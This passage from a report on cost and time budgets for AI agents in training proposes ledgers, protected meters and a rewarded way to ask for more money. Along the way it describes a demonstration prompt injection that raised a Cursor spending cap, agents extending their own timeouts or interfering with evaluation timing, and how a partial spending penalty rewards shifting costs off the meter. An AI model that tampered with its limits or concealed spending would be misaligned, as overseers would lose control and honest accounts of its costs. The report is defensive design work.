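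Sharing one budget among sub-agents also creates a timing problem. Suppose two sub-agents share $10. Both check the balance before either spends anything, then each sends a request that costs $8, for a total of $16. Khan reproduced this kind of error in a test where several sub-agents drew on one budget without coordination and exceeded it in all 30 trials. Three more careful designs never exceeded it in 30 trials each. One was an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes each request reserve its money before another request can check the balance.

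Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns in agent software from 2023 to 2026 and found the uncoordinated pattern in 11 of the catalogued incidents. The reports come from public complaints, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do show that sub-agents that behave correctly can still exceed a budget if the software counts their spending incorrectly.

Spending by ordinary programs is harder to count than spending by sub-agents. The harness runs every sub-agent and can add up the tokens, but a script the agent writes can contact a paid service directly. The request log that Codex kept for dev112 contained none of the paid API calls, because separate Python programs had made them. dev112 found the spending on the billing page. The shared token budget that OpenAI added to Codex the following month covers the session's agent threads, so it would probably not have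 counted these calls either.

dev112 concluded that control over such programs has to come from the credential. The company that issues a key can cap what that key may spend, or the user can keep the key where the agent cannot read it. Either measure works regardless of which program makes the call, which a limit inside the harness cannot do.

### Changing the meter or the limit

Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets a company cap its team's monthly spending. According to ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting*, a developer at the security firm OX Security used up the firm's monthly budget within hours, then discovered that an ordinary user could raise the team's cap to more than $1 million. The administrator received no notification, and Cursor's documentation had suggested that raising the limit was an administrator's job.

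A person found this flaw, but an agent with the same access could have used it. OX Security also built a demonstration attack in which a malicious link inserted a prompt into the user's Cursor chat, opened the billing page and raised the cap. Another link then started an endless series of requests. In the demonstration, text from a stranger, which had no authority over spending, could raise the limit and use up the money.

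Agents can interfere with time limits in the same way. The AI Scientist tried to extend its own timeout, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that some models had interfered with the timing in its evaluations.

Penalties for overspending make the integrity of the meter more important, because the agent can then score higher either by spending less or by having less of its spending counted. If the reward depends only on success and nothing cuts the agent off, a false reading does not increase the agent's reward.

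The earlier example of four attempts with a $10 budget makes this concrete. Under Gate, which gives no credit for a success over budget, only the $9 attempt scores 1. Now suppose the $20 attempt charges $11 to an account that the meter doesn't cover, so that the meter shows $9. The scores become 0, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5:

| Actual spending | Spending on the meter | Result | Score under Gate | Advantage |
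|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $6 | fails | 0 | −0.5 |
| $9 | $9 | succeeds | 1 | +0.5 |
| $14 | $14 | succeeds | 0 | −0.5 |
| $20 | $9 | succeeds | 1 | +0.5 |

Training now reinforces moving spending elsewhere as strongly as economizing, and it discourages the $14 attempt, whose spending was fully visible. A developer who penalizes only part of the spending could thus end up with an agent that hides costs better than one trained on success alone. Lamb and colleagues' experiments could not reveal such an effect, because the harness counted the spending and AppWorld had no second account.

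### Requirements for a training environment

#### One ledger for all resources

The most direct remedy for substitution is to count every resource the agent can use. A developer can convert them all to money and set a single limit on the total. If some resources have no sensible price, each can have its own limit, and the reward can depend on whichever limit the agent has used the largest share of:

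$$c = \max_k \frac{x_k}{B_k}$$

Here *x*ₖ is the amount of resource *k* used and *B*ₖ is the budget for that resource. Suppose an agent may take ten steps and make 20 API calls, and it uses eight steps and 26 calls. The ratios of use to budget are 0.8 and 1.3, so *c* is the larger one, 1.3, and the attempt is over budget. Combining calls into fewer steps still helps, but only until the agent runs out of calls. This version of *c* would work in any of the reward formulas that use *c*.

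Researchers have tested only parts of this. Lin and colleagues gave agents several limits at once in the Warehouse simulation, but mainly to see whether the agents could forecast their needs. Lamb and colleagues list managing several resources jointly as future work. Every budget will also leave some things out, such as the user's attention or the risk of skipping a check, so an agent still needs to know what its budget is for.

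#### Budgets that pass down to helpers

When an agent creates a helper, the helper's allowance should come out of the agent's own. An agent with $50 could give two helpers $15 each and keep $20, and any money the helpers didn't spend would return to it. This would follow the reading of OpenAI's rules in which sub-agents share the parent's limit. Spending by scripts should also come out of the agent's allowance, for example through a separate, capped key for each episode.

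Software can do this reliably. In Khan's multi-agent tests, spending never exceeded the total budget or any helper's share, and programs that copied a budget or reused one after giving it away would not compile. However, each request must reserve enough money for a bad case. Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost, so an agent near the end of its budget would have to give up requests it could afford. Counting the tokens exactly before each request nearly eliminated the excess but added about one to two seconds of delay.

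These tests concern bookkeeping, so they don't establish whether training can teach an agent to divide a budget sensibly, or whether an agent that respects its own limit will create helpers that respect theirs.

#### A meter and limit outside the agent's reach

The agent's login should not allow it to change billing settings, and the code that measures time or money should run where the agent cannot edit it. The developer should also compare the harness's count with the seller's bill. This would have revealed the missing calls in dev112's case within about a day.

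The evidence for this requirement comes more from incidents than from controlled experiments. The requirement also has a drawback for training, because an agent that can never access the limit gets no practice at leaving it alone, much as an agent under a strict cutoff gets no practice at stopping. A developer could therefore include a setting that the agent is able to change but forbidden to, keep the real meter elsewhere, and lower the score of any attempt that touches the setting. The ROME team built similar training examples, but they used a protected system file as the temptation rather than a spending limit.

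#### A rewarded way to stop and ask

An agent scored only on success or failure has little reason to report that its budget is too small. Suppose a developer instead gives 1 for success within budget, 0 for failure within budget, −1 for any overspending, and 0.3 for stopping within budget to ask for more money. The agent then does best on average by asking when its chance of finishing with the remaining budget is below 30 percent and continuing when it is above, and it never gains by overspending.

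This score would also provide a learning signal on tasks that the agent cannot complete. If the agent fails within budget on seven of eight attempts and asks for more money on the eighth, the eighth attempt has an advantage of about +0.26 and the others have about −0.04, so training makes asking more likely.

The agent could learn to ask too readily. A score of 0.9 for asking would make it give up on tasks it had an 80 percent chance of finishing. Granting every request and giving full marks for the result would be just as bad, because the agent would learn to ask for money on every task. The developer could reserve the 0.3 score for asking for tasks whose budgets are known to be too small, refuse some reasonable requests, and check the agent's reported spending against the ledger. Spending beyond the original limit after a refusal would still score −1.

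Some evidence suggests that giving models an alternative to shortcuts helps even without training. In the small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took far fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report being stuck, although they got no reward for using it. No one has tested how agents would behave after training that rewards requests, especially when a request is refused.
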